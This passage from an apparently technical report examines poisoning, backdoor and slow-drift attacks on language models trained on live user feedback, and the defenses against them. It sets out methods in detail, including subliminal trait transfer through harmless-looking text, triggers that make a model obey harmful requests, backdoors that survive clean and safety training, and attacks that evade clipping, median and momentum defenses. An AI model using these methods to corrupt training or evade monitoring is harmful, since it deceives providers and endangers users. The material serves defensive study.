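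That works because dangerous biology is recognizable from the text, which is often not true of a dishonest rating. If a user gives a good answer a thumbs-down, the conversation contains nothing objectionable, and a judge can reject the rating only because its own would differ. A provider that drops every rating that differs from its judge's will train the model on the judge's preferences instead of the users'. Judges are more useful for written corrections, which they can check for false claims, advertising or hidden instructions.

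**Influence estimates** start from an output and ask which training examples made it more likely. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. If *z* is a training example and *q* is an answer of interest, the estimated effect of giving *z* slightly more weight is

influence of z on q ≈ ∇log p(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(z)

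Here p is the probability the model gives to a text, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Without H, the expression measures whether training on *z* moves the parameters in a direction that makes *q* more likely. FLTrust makes a similar comparison, but with a trusted direction instead of a forbidden one.

Influence estimates require the provider to know which answer it is worried about, so they are more useful for investigating a problem than for preventing one. Even in an investigation, they can lead the provider to blame the wrong people. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* describes a federated method that looks for the clients responsible after someone finds a misclassified input. On CIFAR-10, the full method flagged no honest clients, but a variant that used only the misclassified input flagged more than 10% of them.

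**Projection onto trait directions** measures how a text affects the model's internal activations. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and then to avoid it. The average difference between the activations in the two cases gives a direction, *v*, for the trait. To screen a training example, they measured how far its response lies along *v* and subtracted the same measurement for the model's own response to the same prompt. A large positive difference predicts that training on the example will strengthen the trait.

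In real chat data, examples with high scores produced more of the unwanted trait than random examples did, even after a language model had removed those that openly displayed it. Some of the connections were not obvious, such as romantic role-play increasing flattery.

The method would need to change for live training on ratings, because the rated responses are the model's own and the difference is always about zero. A provider could instead compare the responses that an account rewards with those it rejects. If the rewarded ones consistently lie further along the flattery direction, the account is training the model to flatter, whether or not the user intends it.

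### Harmless-looking text that carries a trait

Even a perfect reader can't always find an anomaly by reading the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

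The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. A model that had become malicious after training on insecure code wrote numbers, and the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to about 10% of neutral questions, while the original model gave none. Language models could not reliably find the trait in the data when asked.

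The effect depends on the two models having the same or nearly the same starting parameters. It mostly disappeared when the numbers came from a different model family, so the signal is not in the meaning of the numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of why shared starting parameters matter. If two models start from the same parameters, a small training step that moves the second towards any of the first's outputs also moves the second's parameters towards the first's.

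An attacker can meet this condition in live training by using the deployed model itself. The attacker could tell the model to adopt a trait, collect harmless-looking text from it, and paste that text into other conversations as corrections. If the provider trains on what users write, the text would enter the training data, and a classifier would find nothing wrong with it. But the experiments trained the copy entirely on such text, while 100 accounts would normally supply only a thousandth of the data. I expect clipping and caps on data to weaken this attack, since they don't depend on recognizing it.

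### Most flagged users are honest

Suppose a provider has a detector that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. Of the 100,000 users in the running example, it flags 99 of the 100 attackers and 999 of the 99,900 honest users. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged accounts, or 9%, are attackers. For half of the flagged accounts to be attackers, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, and none of the methods above comes close to that on users this varied.

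How much it matters that honest users are flagged depends on what the provider does next. If it leaves the flagged updates out of one round, it loses 1% of its honest data, which is a small loss. If it closes the accounts, it removes ten honest customers for every attacker. If it has people review each case, they will have about 37,000 cases a week.

Waiting for a second flag helps a great deal if the detector's mistakes are random. Only 98 attackers and about 10 honest users would be flagged two rounds in a row, so 91% of those flagged would be hostile. But the mistakes mostly aren't random. Honest users look unusual because of who they are and what they do, so one who looks unusual this morning will probably look unusual this afternoon. In the worst case, the second round flags the same 999 honest users as the first.

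Each method has its own typical victims:

| What the method compares with | Honest users it is likely to flag |
|---|---|
| Trusted data | People with needs the provider didn't anticipate, such as those reporting the wrong dosages |
| Other accounts | A class working on one assignment, or colleagues using the same code |
| The largest cluster | Speakers of less common languages |
| The direction of greatest variation | The heaviest users of the most popular subject |
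| The account's own past | Anyone who starts a new job or project |
| A classifier's idea of harmful text | Security researchers, or novelists writing a villain |

Screening that excludes the same 1% of users every round can remove a whole subject from the model's training, whereas excluding a random 1% would hardly change the model. It may also miss attackers who imitate ordinary users.

A provider can check for this by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. With the detector above, about nine in a sample of 100 would come from attackers, and the other 91 would show which honest users the provider was about to ignore.

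## Backdoors and other narrow attacks that leave average performance intact

An attacker who wants wrong answers on one subject only has to outweigh the honest users whose data bears on that subject. If there are few such users, almost nothing corrects the change, and the model's average accuracy stays the same.

A toy model shows the size of the effect. Suppose one parameter *w* decides how the model answers a certain question. Honest users' data calls for w = 0, and the attacker wants w = 1. In each round, every user who raises the question contributes the distance from *w* to the value they want, and everyone else contributes zero. With *A* hostile accounts, *H* honest users who raise the question and *n* users in all, the plain average changes *w* by

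(A·(1 − w) − H·w)/n

This is zero when w = A/(A + H), so *w* settles at that value. The total number of users affects how fast *w* moves but not its final value. The table uses the running example, with 100 hostile accounts among 100,000 users and a round every five hours. The last column assumes that the provider eventually closes the hostile accounts.

| Honest users who raise the question each round | Where *w* settles | Time for half the change to fade afterwards |
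|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | A day and a half |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | Two weeks |
| 100 | 0.50 | 20 weeks |
| 10 | 0.91 | Four years |
| None | 1.00 | Never |

In a real model, the same parameters affect behavior on many subjects, so honest training on other subjects also disturbs a planted change, and even a backdoor that honest users never encounter tends to fade. But the experiments below mostly follow the pattern in the table.

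### The dispute over clipping and noise

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one participant could plant a backdoor in one round. The attacker trained a model with the backdoor, then scaled up its update so that the backdoor would survive averaging. In one test, 100 participants trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the attacker made it label certain cars as birds. In another, 83,293 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word, and the attacker chose how it would complete a particular sentence, for example with a brand of phone. The backdoor worked almost every time immediately after the attack, and accuracy on everything else was unaffected.

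The backdoor then faded, faster for green cars than for cars in front of a striped wall, probably because green cars look more like the honest participants' photographs. In the word model, it lasted longer for rare sentences than for common ones. In that model, 94% of the parameters represent individual words, and a participant changes only those for words in its own data, so honest users seldom change the parameters for a rare trigger.

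Attackers who could only supply data did much worse, and failed completely in a single round. Over many rounds, 8 attackers who scaled up their updates were enough, among 80,000 participants, to make the word backdoor work half the time. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many participants data poisoning needed to do the same, 400 in its introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in its results. Even 400 is 0.5% of participants, five times the share in the running example.

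Sun and colleagues objected that these tests gave honest participants no examples of the targeted inputs. In their own digit tests, honest clients could hold correctly labeled versions of the targeted 7s. The attack was much weaker when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of clients. It also got harder as the attacker targeted more people's handwriting, partly because honest clients then had more examples to correct the model with. Clipping and a little noise weakened the attack further. Sun and colleagues claimed only that these two defenses "mitigate" the attacks, and they warned that an attacker who planned over several rounds might do better, though people sometimes cite the paper as proof that the defenses are enough.

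In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded by choosing what they called edge cases, natural inputs that are very unlikely to appear in honest clients' data. They used the same digit data as Sun and colleagues, but took their 7s from old Swedish church records. In other tests, they labeled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and positive tweets about the Greek director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

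One hostile client took part once every ten rounds. When it could choose the update it sent, the attack got past clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. Krum helped the attack in the rounds when it selected the hostile update. When the client could only supply poisoned data, the attack still got past clipping and the geometric median, but it usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum because training on that data made the client's updates unusually large.

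Wang and colleagues then gave some of the edge cases, correctly labeled, to honest clients. In all five of their tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held a larger share of these examples, though it was still fairly strong when they held half. This largely reconciles the two papers, since clipping works when enough honest users can correct the change and works badly otherwise. Lycklama and colleagues found the same difference between common and rare inputs.

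Clipping might still help if a backdoor needed a large change to the parameters, but it often doesn't. Wang and colleagues proved a bound for one layer of a simple neural network. Suppose an attacker could already fool the model on *m* rare inputs by altering each of them by at most ε. Then some change to the layer's weights makes the model give the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs, while its answers on the ordinary data stay the same. The size of this change is at most

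ε · √m / ρ

where ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to the different examples are. A backdoor on a few inputs in a model that is easy to fool can therefore be small enough to fit under a clipping threshold. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many neurons as there are examples, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model trained on billions of interactions. In their experiments, though, larger models were easier to backdoor than smaller ones.

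The defenses that stopped edge-case attacks also excluded honest people with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients some Southwest photographs, and Krum never selected any of them. Multi-Krum selected them only when several appeared in the same round. In a separate test, one honest client held 588 correctly labeled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the final model was bad at recognizing WOW planes. Adding enough noise to stop the backdoor reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on other images. These defenses would probably also exclude the users who report wrong dosages.

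### How long a backdoor lasts

In federated learning, an attacker usually gets only a few chances to take part, so a backdoor is much more useful if it outlasts the attack. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, measured a backdoor's lifespan by counting the rounds after the attacker leaves in which it still works more than half the time.

Most of the length of the average honest update lies in a small share of the parameters. Neurotoxin estimates which parameters these are from the previous round's change to the model, then plants the backdoor in the others. Honest users rarely change those other parameters, so they rarely erase the backdoor.

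The server clipped updates in every experiment, using the tightest threshold that didn't slow honest learning. These are the lifespans in rounds for next-word prediction on Reddit:

| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger of one common word | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round, one of them hostile in 150 rounds | 56 | 154 |
| Clipping without added noise | 17 | 70 |
| Clipping with a little noise | 13 | 41 |

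In the second test, only 150 of 300,000 updates were hostile. Noise hurt Neurotoxin more than the ordinary backdoor, because Neurotoxin uses parameters that other updates barely change. A defense that changes only the parameters with the largest combined updates should work particularly well against this attack. It helped but didn't fully remove the backdoor.

*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) presents a backdoor attack called MIGO, which blends hostile updates with honest ones. The paper reports that MIGO outperformed four earlier backdoor attacks in most of the configurations tested. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes another attack, Chameleon, which changes the poisoned data to make the backdoor last longer.

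Users of a deployed model can't choose which parameters their feedback changes. But they can give feedback on an obscure subject, which probably has a similar effect, especially in a mixture-of-experts model where some parameters are rarely used. In live training, a backdoor's durability matters only after the provider finds and closes the hostile accounts, because until then they can take part in every round. At five hours a round, a backdoor that lasts 154 rounds without them would keep working for another month.

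### Counting poisoned examples instead of measuring their share

Nearly all the results in this field describe the attacker by a fraction, δ. This makes sense for attacks on overall accuracy, where hostile and honest data have opposing effects on the same behavior. But if the honest data contains no information about the trigger, it isn't obvious why adding more of it should help.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary document, a fixed trigger phrase and then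 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each setting.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had required a fixed fraction of the training data, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, would have needed over 5,000 poisoned documents.

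Fine-tuning, the later stage of training on a smaller set of examples, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the data set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. Their fitted curve for that model implies that an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples when the data set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They caution that such fits are sensitive to the choice of data.

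A likely reason is that training proceeds in batches. The Llama runs used 32 examples per step at every data set size, so a poisoned example always had 1/32 of the weight in its step. More clean data meant more steps without poison, and those steps put little pressure on the model to lose the backdoor.

The same thing could happen in live training. Suppose a provider trains on 10 million interactions a week in batches of 1,000, and 250 of the interactions are hostile. The attacker fraction δ is then 0.0025%, and about 250 of the 10,000 training steps include a hostile interaction, which has a thousandth of the weight in its batch. If honest use doubles, δ halves, and so does any bound proportional to it, including the clipping bound averaged over the week. But about 250 steps still include a hostile interaction with the same weight.

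A guarantee for a fixed δ can therefore hold even when the attack succeeds. It limits how far the combined update can be from the honest one, averaged over all the parameters, but not how much the answer to a particular prompt can change.

Dilution works better if the provider takes a single step per round on everyone's data, as in the running example. Doubling the number of users then halves each hostile account's weight, unless the provider also raises the learning rate, which is common with larger batches. In the toy model, halving the weight doubles the time the attacker needs, but it doesn't change where *w* settles unless some of the new users raise the question too.

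The number of poisoned examples an attack needs isn't always 250. Lowering the learning rate increased it, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a sixteenfold reduction raised it from 20 to 90. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch also made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Accounts that contribute a little poisoned data in every round would provide those steps.

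The evidence has other limits for live training. Souly and colleagues trained without clipping or any robust aggregation rule. Their backdoors were simple, and more complex behavior may need more examples. Their attacker also wrote both the trigger and the response, which is much closer to submitting written corrections than to rating responses.

### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

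A provider that retrains every few hours keeps adding clean data, which can weaken backdoors planted earlier. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later training on clean data eventually cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. When they planted the German backdoor during the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, more pretraining on ordinary text weakened it only slowly. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, and they couldn't explain why.

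Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the Pythia backdoor too. Further clean training soon stopped this, while the real trigger kept working much of the time. Standard tests didn't reveal the backdoor either, as the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on seven benchmarks. Cursor's check for regressions before each release would probably miss a change like this unless a test task happened to contain the trigger.

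Training directly against the unwanted behavior worked much better. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same approach reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger, but the researchers had to know that the problem was unwanted German. Souly and colleagues also cite a study of Anthropic's Claude models in which backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in the larger models, so success on these models may not carry over to the largest ones.

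A provider could use the same idea in advance by adding its own correct examples on subjects where a wrong answer would be dangerous and few users would correct it. In the toy model, limiting 100 hostile accounts to a tenth of the change they want takes 900 honest contributions per round on that subject. This is practical for a list of medicines, but the provider has to know which subjects to include.

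## Small biases that accumulate over many update rounds

The defenses described so far mostly work on one round at a time. Clipping limits how far a group of accounts can move the model in a round, and most screening methods flag updates that differ sharply from the others in the same round. An attacker who takes part in every round can stay within these limits and still move the model a long way, because small pushes in the same direction add up while the differences between honest users largely cancel.

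### How a small push outgrows the noise

Suppose the provider in the running example clips every update to length τ = 1, and each honest user's update is random noise of length 1, independent across users and rounds. The 100 hostile accounts all send the same vector of length 1. In one round, they add a vector of length 100/100,000 = 0.001 to the average, while the honest noise in the average has length 1/√100,000, or about 0.003. The attack makes the average only about 5% longer.

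Small biases in the same direction add up in proportion to the number of update rounds, while independent noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number.

| Rounds | Time | Attackers' total push | Accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 2 days | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 144 | 30 days | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| 1,750 | 1 year | 1.75 | 0.13 |

This calculation makes several assumptions, and each one matters.

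On an obscure subject that few honest users raise, almost nothing in the honest data pulls the model back. If honest updates undid 1% of the drift each round, a bias that adds 0.001 per round would stop increasing the drift once it reached 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

The provider doesn't know which direction to check. If the noise spreads evenly over a million directions, its component along any one direction is only about 0.000003 per round. The attackers' push is more than 300 times as large, so a provider who knew its direction could detect the attack in the first round.

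The calculation also leaves out what the model learns from honest users. In the running example, the average of the honest updates has a length of about 0.02. If it pointed the same way for eight rounds, it would move the model by 0.16, which is more than the attackers manage in a month. So the total distance the model has moved is a poor way to detect an attack, because ordinary learning accounts for most of it.

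Finally, the attackers take part in every round and always push in the same direction. To approximate this, users of a deployed model would have to consistently reward the same behavior.

### Two attacks that hide in the noise

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far attackers can shift an update while staying within the normal variation among honest participants. For each parameter, every hostile participant sends the honest mean plus *z* standard deviations, with *z* chosen so that this value is likely to become the median. If 24 of 50 participants are hostile, they need two honest participants with values above theirs to make a majority of 26. Two is 4% of 50, and in a normal distribution 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so *z* is 1.75. As in the earlier attack on the trimmed mean, the attackers can estimate the mean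 and standard deviation from their own devices.

Smaller values of *z* also get past Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbors. If honest values vary independently with standard deviation σ in each of *d* parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ², and the squared distance from the hostile update to an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ². When *z* is below 1, the hostile update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

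Baruch and colleagues cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50% with an attack in which 20% of participants were hostile. They also used the attack to plant backdoors without hurting accuracy.

The attack is much weaker when few participants are hostile. In the running example, the attackers would need 49,901 honest users with more extreme values, and *z* falls to about 0.0025. But the median doesn't stop the drift either. If honest values are normally distributed, 100 hostile values on one side shift the median by about 0.00125σ per round, while the median's ordinary noise is about 0.004σ. This ratio is the same as under clipping, so the accumulated shift again equals the accumulated noise after ten rounds.

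*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes inner-product manipulation. Training makes progress only if the combined update points at least partly in the direction of the true gradient, meaning that their inner product is not negative. The usual guarantees limit only the distance between the combined update and the honest average. Late in training the honest average is short, so a vector can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

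In a toy example, honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction from the honest average. Against Krum, the attackers all send the honest average, reversed and scaled down, because Krum favors identical updates.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, of whom 12 were hostile in the test against the median and 11 in the test against Krum. The attack depends on attackers making up nearly half the participants. If a fraction δ of participants are attackers who send −ε times the honest average, the plain average of all updates is the honest average multiplied by 1 − δ(1 + ε). With δ = 0.001 and ε below 1, this slows learning by less than 0.2%.

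*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives one formula for both attacks. Every hostile participant sends the honest average plus ζ times an attack vector. In *A Little Is Enough* that vector is the negative of the standard deviations, and in inner-product manipulation it is the negative of the honest average.

In *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022), Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues give the best evidence that the damage comes from accumulation. They found that the *A Little Is Enough* attack pushes in nearly the same direction across successive rounds, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, because the standard deviations of honest updates change slowly. Then they reversed the push in every other round, keeping its size the same. The ordinary attack defeats the trimmed mean, but the alternating version had no lasting effect on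 it, and training converged normally.

### Why a server needs records

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no training method can fully correct this kind of bias if it ignores who sent which update. However long training runs, there are problems on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

δσ²/μ

where σ² is the variance of honest updates and μ is the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly honest data pull the model back when it strays. The smaller μ is, the larger the error can be, and it has no upper limit as μ approaches zero. The theorem covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. It also covers centered clipping used alone, which keeps the previous round's result but no record of who sent what.

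The proof constructs two situations that such a server cannot distinguish. In the running example, suppose about 100 of the 100,000 updates in each round call for a certain change and the rest don't.

- In one situation, everyone is honest. Each user meets a real problem about once in a thousand rounds, so different people report it each time, and the model should change.
- In the other, no honest user has the problem. The same 100 hostile accounts report it in every round, and the model should stay as it is.

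A server that ignores identities receives the same collection of updates in both situations, so it produces the same model, which must be wrong in at least one of them. More rounds don't help, because each round also looks the same in both. A server that keeps records can easily tell the situations apart, because after 30 days the reports have come from about 13,400 different accounts if everyone is honest and from 100 if not.

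The constant floor in the theorem comes from an extreme case where, with δ = 0.001, the rare honest updates are about 77 times as long as a typical one. If no honest update is longer than τ, the best models in the two situations differ by only about δτ/μ. The clipped average makes an error of about that size when the reports are hostile, so a better rule that doesn't track accounts could at most halve the worst-case error.

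### Worker momentum

The remedy in Karimireddy and colleagues is for each participant to send a running average of its updates instead of the latest one:

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) · xᵢ(t) + β · mᵢ(t − 1)

Here xᵢ(t) is participant *i*'s update in round *t*, and β is between 0 and 1. This method, called worker momentum, averages each participant's updates over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. The server then uses a robust rule such as centered clipping to combine the running averages.

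Averaging over rounds shrinks independent noise but not a constant bias. With β = 0.99, an honest user whose updates are pure noise of length 1 has a running average of length about 0.07. An account that sends the same vector of length 1 every round has a running average whose length approaches 1, about 14 times as long, so screening can detect it or clipping can shorten it.

The attackers could shrink their updates to 0.07 to blend in, but their push would then take about 200 times as many rounds to match the accumulated noise. In the running example, that would take nearly 14 months instead of two days.

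Real users' updates aren't independent between rounds, since people have lasting habits and interests. If each honest update has a constant part one tenth as long as the whole, the length of the running average settles at about 0.12 of an update's length instead of 0.07, which lets attackers hide a larger bias. A robust rule would also penalize honest users who keep reporting the same real problem.

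With momentum and an aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient shrinks toward zero, at a rate of about

√(σ²/T · (1/n + δ))

after *T* rounds. The permanent floor disappears. In the running example, δ is 100 times as large as 1/n, so this bound is about ten times what it would be with no attackers.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, momentum generally improved every rule, especially against the two attacks above. The tests of inner-product manipulation used 11 hostile machines out of 25 instead of the usual 5. Centered clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

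### The attack on centered clipping

That result didn't last. Centered clipping measures each update's distance from a reference point, which is the previous round's combined update. Özfatura and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks had placed their updates near the current honest average instead. As a result, much of what centered clipping removed was the gap between the two points. An attacker who knows the reference can avoid this. Every participant in federated learning can easily find the reference, because they receive the new model each round and can work out the last combined update from the change in the model and the learning rate.

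Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, works as follows:

1. Choose a target direction, mostly the previous round's result with a little of the current honest average.
2. Construct a vector at right angles to it.
3. Add a short step along that vector to the previous round's result, and send the sum.

Clipping barely shortens a small biased update, because the update lies close to the reference. Clipping depends only on distance, so it doesn't penalize the update's unusual direction. Part of the bias enters the combined update, which becomes the reference for the next round, so the reference shifts in the attacker's direction. Momentum even helps the attacker, because it makes the reference change slowly and keeps the biased updates aligned.

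The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 5 of 25 participants are hostile and every device holds similar data. Centered clipping had 85% to 87% accuracy under simple label flipping.

| Rule | *A Little Is Enough*: no momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | Relocated attack: no momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping (τ = 1) | 37% | 80% | 85% | 23% | 46% | 49% |
| Geometric median | 32% | 32% | 72% | 38% | 43% | 53% |
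| Trimmed mean | 50% | 72% | 83% | 61% | 62% | 66% |

Momentum mostly defeated the older attack but not the one designed to get around it. Accuracy also depended heavily on the number of attackers. With β = 0.9, centered clipping kept 85% accuracy against one attacker among 25 participants, 72% against three and 34% against seven. Even one in 25 is 40 times the share of attackers in the running example.

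Özfatura and colleagues also proposed a repair, sequential centered clipping. The server sorts participants by how closely their updates match the reference, then forms small groups that each mix close and distant matches. It clips the groups' averages one after another, and each result becomes the reference for the next group, so attackers can't predict which reference will apply to them. With β = 0.9, this restored accuracy to nearly its level without an attack. The protection weakens when several attackers land in the same group. Its designers also ran the tests themselves, so an attack tailored to it may do better.

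Users of a deployed model usually don't receive its parameters, so they couldn't carry out the relocated attack as described. The weakness still matters to a provider because any defense that judges what is normal from recent output can drift along with the model.

### Accounts without a history

Worker momentum works only if the hostile participants stay the same from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different participants can be hostile in each round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those that keep records. They suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification.

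An attacker on a web service can switch accounts between rounds. Using 100 fresh accounts in each of a month's 144 rounds takes 14,400 accounts instead of 100, and their records would look much like those of honest users who each report a rare problem once. Whether this attack is practical depends almost entirely on the price of an account. The attack costs $144 a month at one cent per account and $360,000 at $25, the earlier estimate for a physical device.

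Momentum still gives some protection here because each running average starts at zero. With β = 0.99, a new account's first update counts for only 1% of its length. If the server includes only accounts that are active in the current round, throwaway accounts lose 99% of their influence. Honest newcomers start with the same reduction and need 100 active rounds to reach 63% of full influence, which takes almost two years for someone who uses the product once a week.

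An attacker can also create accounts early, have a script use them normally for a few weeks, and attack once they have a history. Waiting periods are therefore much more useful when the provider also limits how many accounts one party can open, for example by requiring a payment method. A company whose users are all identified employees meets the requirements for momentum, at least for the employees who use the model often.

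### Checking against a fixed reference

A provider can monitor the model instead of relying on account histories. It keeps a fixed earlier version as a reference and compares each new checkpoint with it. Comparing parameters takes little compute but is not very informative, for the reason given above. Comparing behavior on a fixed set of prompts works better because it measures changes in directions the provider cares about.

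Suppose hostile accounts raise the chance that the model recommends a certain product by 0.05 percentage points a round, starting from 10%. If the provider runs 1,000 prompts on the model before and after a round, the random error in the difference is about 1.3 points, so one round's change is too small to detect. After 144 rounds, the difference from the original model is 7.2 points, about five times the random error. The test can detect this only if the provider thought to include prompts about the product.

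The comparison has to be with an old version. If the provider compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, the measured change never exceeds 0.05 points. A limit on parameter movement has the same problem. In the drift example, a limit of 0.1 in the attackers' direction would stop them after 100 rounds if the reference stayed fixed. If the reference were replaced every round, they would move only 0.001 before each reset and could continue forever. Replacing it once a month would allow up to 0.1 a month, or 1.2 a year.

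Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov studied this problem for online anomaly detectors in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010). Their detector keeps a center, the average of past data points, and rejects anything farther from it than a radius *r*. Each point it accepts moves the center a little, so an attacker can repeatedly submit points just inside the boundary until the detector accepts something it would originally have rejected.

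The number of points an attacker needs to move the detector's center depends on how the detector discards old data. Suppose it starts with *N* points and the attacker supplies all the new ones. If the detector averages its latest *N* points and drops one near the old center for each new one, each hostile point moves the center by r/N, so moving it by 5r takes 5N points. If the detector never discards anything, each new point moves the center less than the one before, and the same movement takes about 147N points.

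Honest data make the attack harder still. If a fraction ν of the accepted points are hostile and the honest points remain centered on the original value, the center stops drifting once it has moved by r·ν/(1 − ν), where r is the radius. At ν = 0.1%, that is about a thousandth of the radius. Kloft and Laskov likewise concluded that the attack works well when the attacker has unlimited control of the traffic, and that its effect is strictly bounded otherwise.

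Recommendation feeds have the same weakness. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, attacked a simulated feed that ranks posts by their similarity to a user's profile and to the last five posts the user liked. The user was an AI agent that manages a social media account. The attackers wrote a chain of posts in five stages, each a little less similar to the profile than the last. In a typical case, the target similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.68, although the feed's ordinary cutoff was about 0.8. Each like moved the feed's reference closer to the next stage, so the feed selected posts that it would have rejected on similarity to the profile alone. The attack did not change any model parameters.

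A provider can't compare the model with the same reference version forever, because the model is supposed to change. One compromise is to compare each checkpoint with several older versions, such as those from a day, a month and six months ago. People should review how the current model's behavior differs from the oldest version's before the provider replaces that version with a newer one. This review also catches drift that honest users cause, which no method of finding hostile accounts would detect.

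### Cumulative budgets and rollback

Another option is to limit how far each account can move the model over the account's lifetime, measured by the length of the sum of its updates. After 144 rounds, an honest user's independent updates of length 1 add up to a vector of length about 12, because they partly cancel. A hostile account's updates of the same length, all pointing in one direction, add up to a vector of length 144. Adding up the lengths of the updates instead would give 144 for both accounts.

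An honest user's total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the limit can grow at the same rate. If the provider sets the limit at 1.5·√T after *T* rounds, honest users will rarely reach it, because their totals are about √T. The 100 hostile accounts can push the model by at most 0.0015·√T, which stays below the accumulated noise of about 0.0032·√T however long the attack lasts.

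Storing a full running total for every account would require about as much space as the 200 petabytes of updates discussed earlier. But the provider needs only the length of each total, which it can estimate to within about 1% by applying the same random projection to every update and keeping a running total of 10,000 numbers per account. These shorter totals would take up about 4 gigabytes for 100,000 accounts, though projecting each update takes some computation.

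The budget has the same two weaknesses as momentum. It restricts honest users who have a lasting need, and a new account starts with a new budget. An attacker with 14,400 single-use accounts could push the model by the full 0.144 in a month, the same as without a budget.

If a provider discovers an attack, it can roll back to a checkpoint from before the attack, but it then loses everything honest users have taught the model since. It could instead replay the rounds without the hostile accounts, but replaying a month means repeating 144 rounds. Honest users also gave their feedback in those rounds on checkpoints that the attack had already changed, so it would be somewhat out of date for the repaired model.

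A repair that takes less computation is to recompute only the hostile accounts' contributions and subtract them. In the running example, that means recomputing 14,400 of the 14.4 million updates, or 0.1%. The provider would have to keep all 144 checkpoints, since each contribution depends on the model at the time. The result would still be approximate, because the hostile updates also changed how later honest updates affected the model.

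### Certificates against attackers who adapt

All the calculations above assume a particular kind of attack. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) looked for bounds that hold against any attacker, including one who watches every version of the model and adjusts. In their setting, each new data point has a fixed probability of being hostile, and the attacker can choose the content of hostile points freely within some limit, such as a maximum length.

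Their method uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model θ. Suppose there is a constant C such that, for every state and every choice the attacker could make,

harm(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) ≤ C

where θ′ is the state after the next update and E[λ(θ′)] is the expected value of λ there. The long-run average harm can then be no more than C. When the inequality is added up over many rounds, the λ terms cancel except for the first and the last, and dividing by the number of rounds makes those two negligible.

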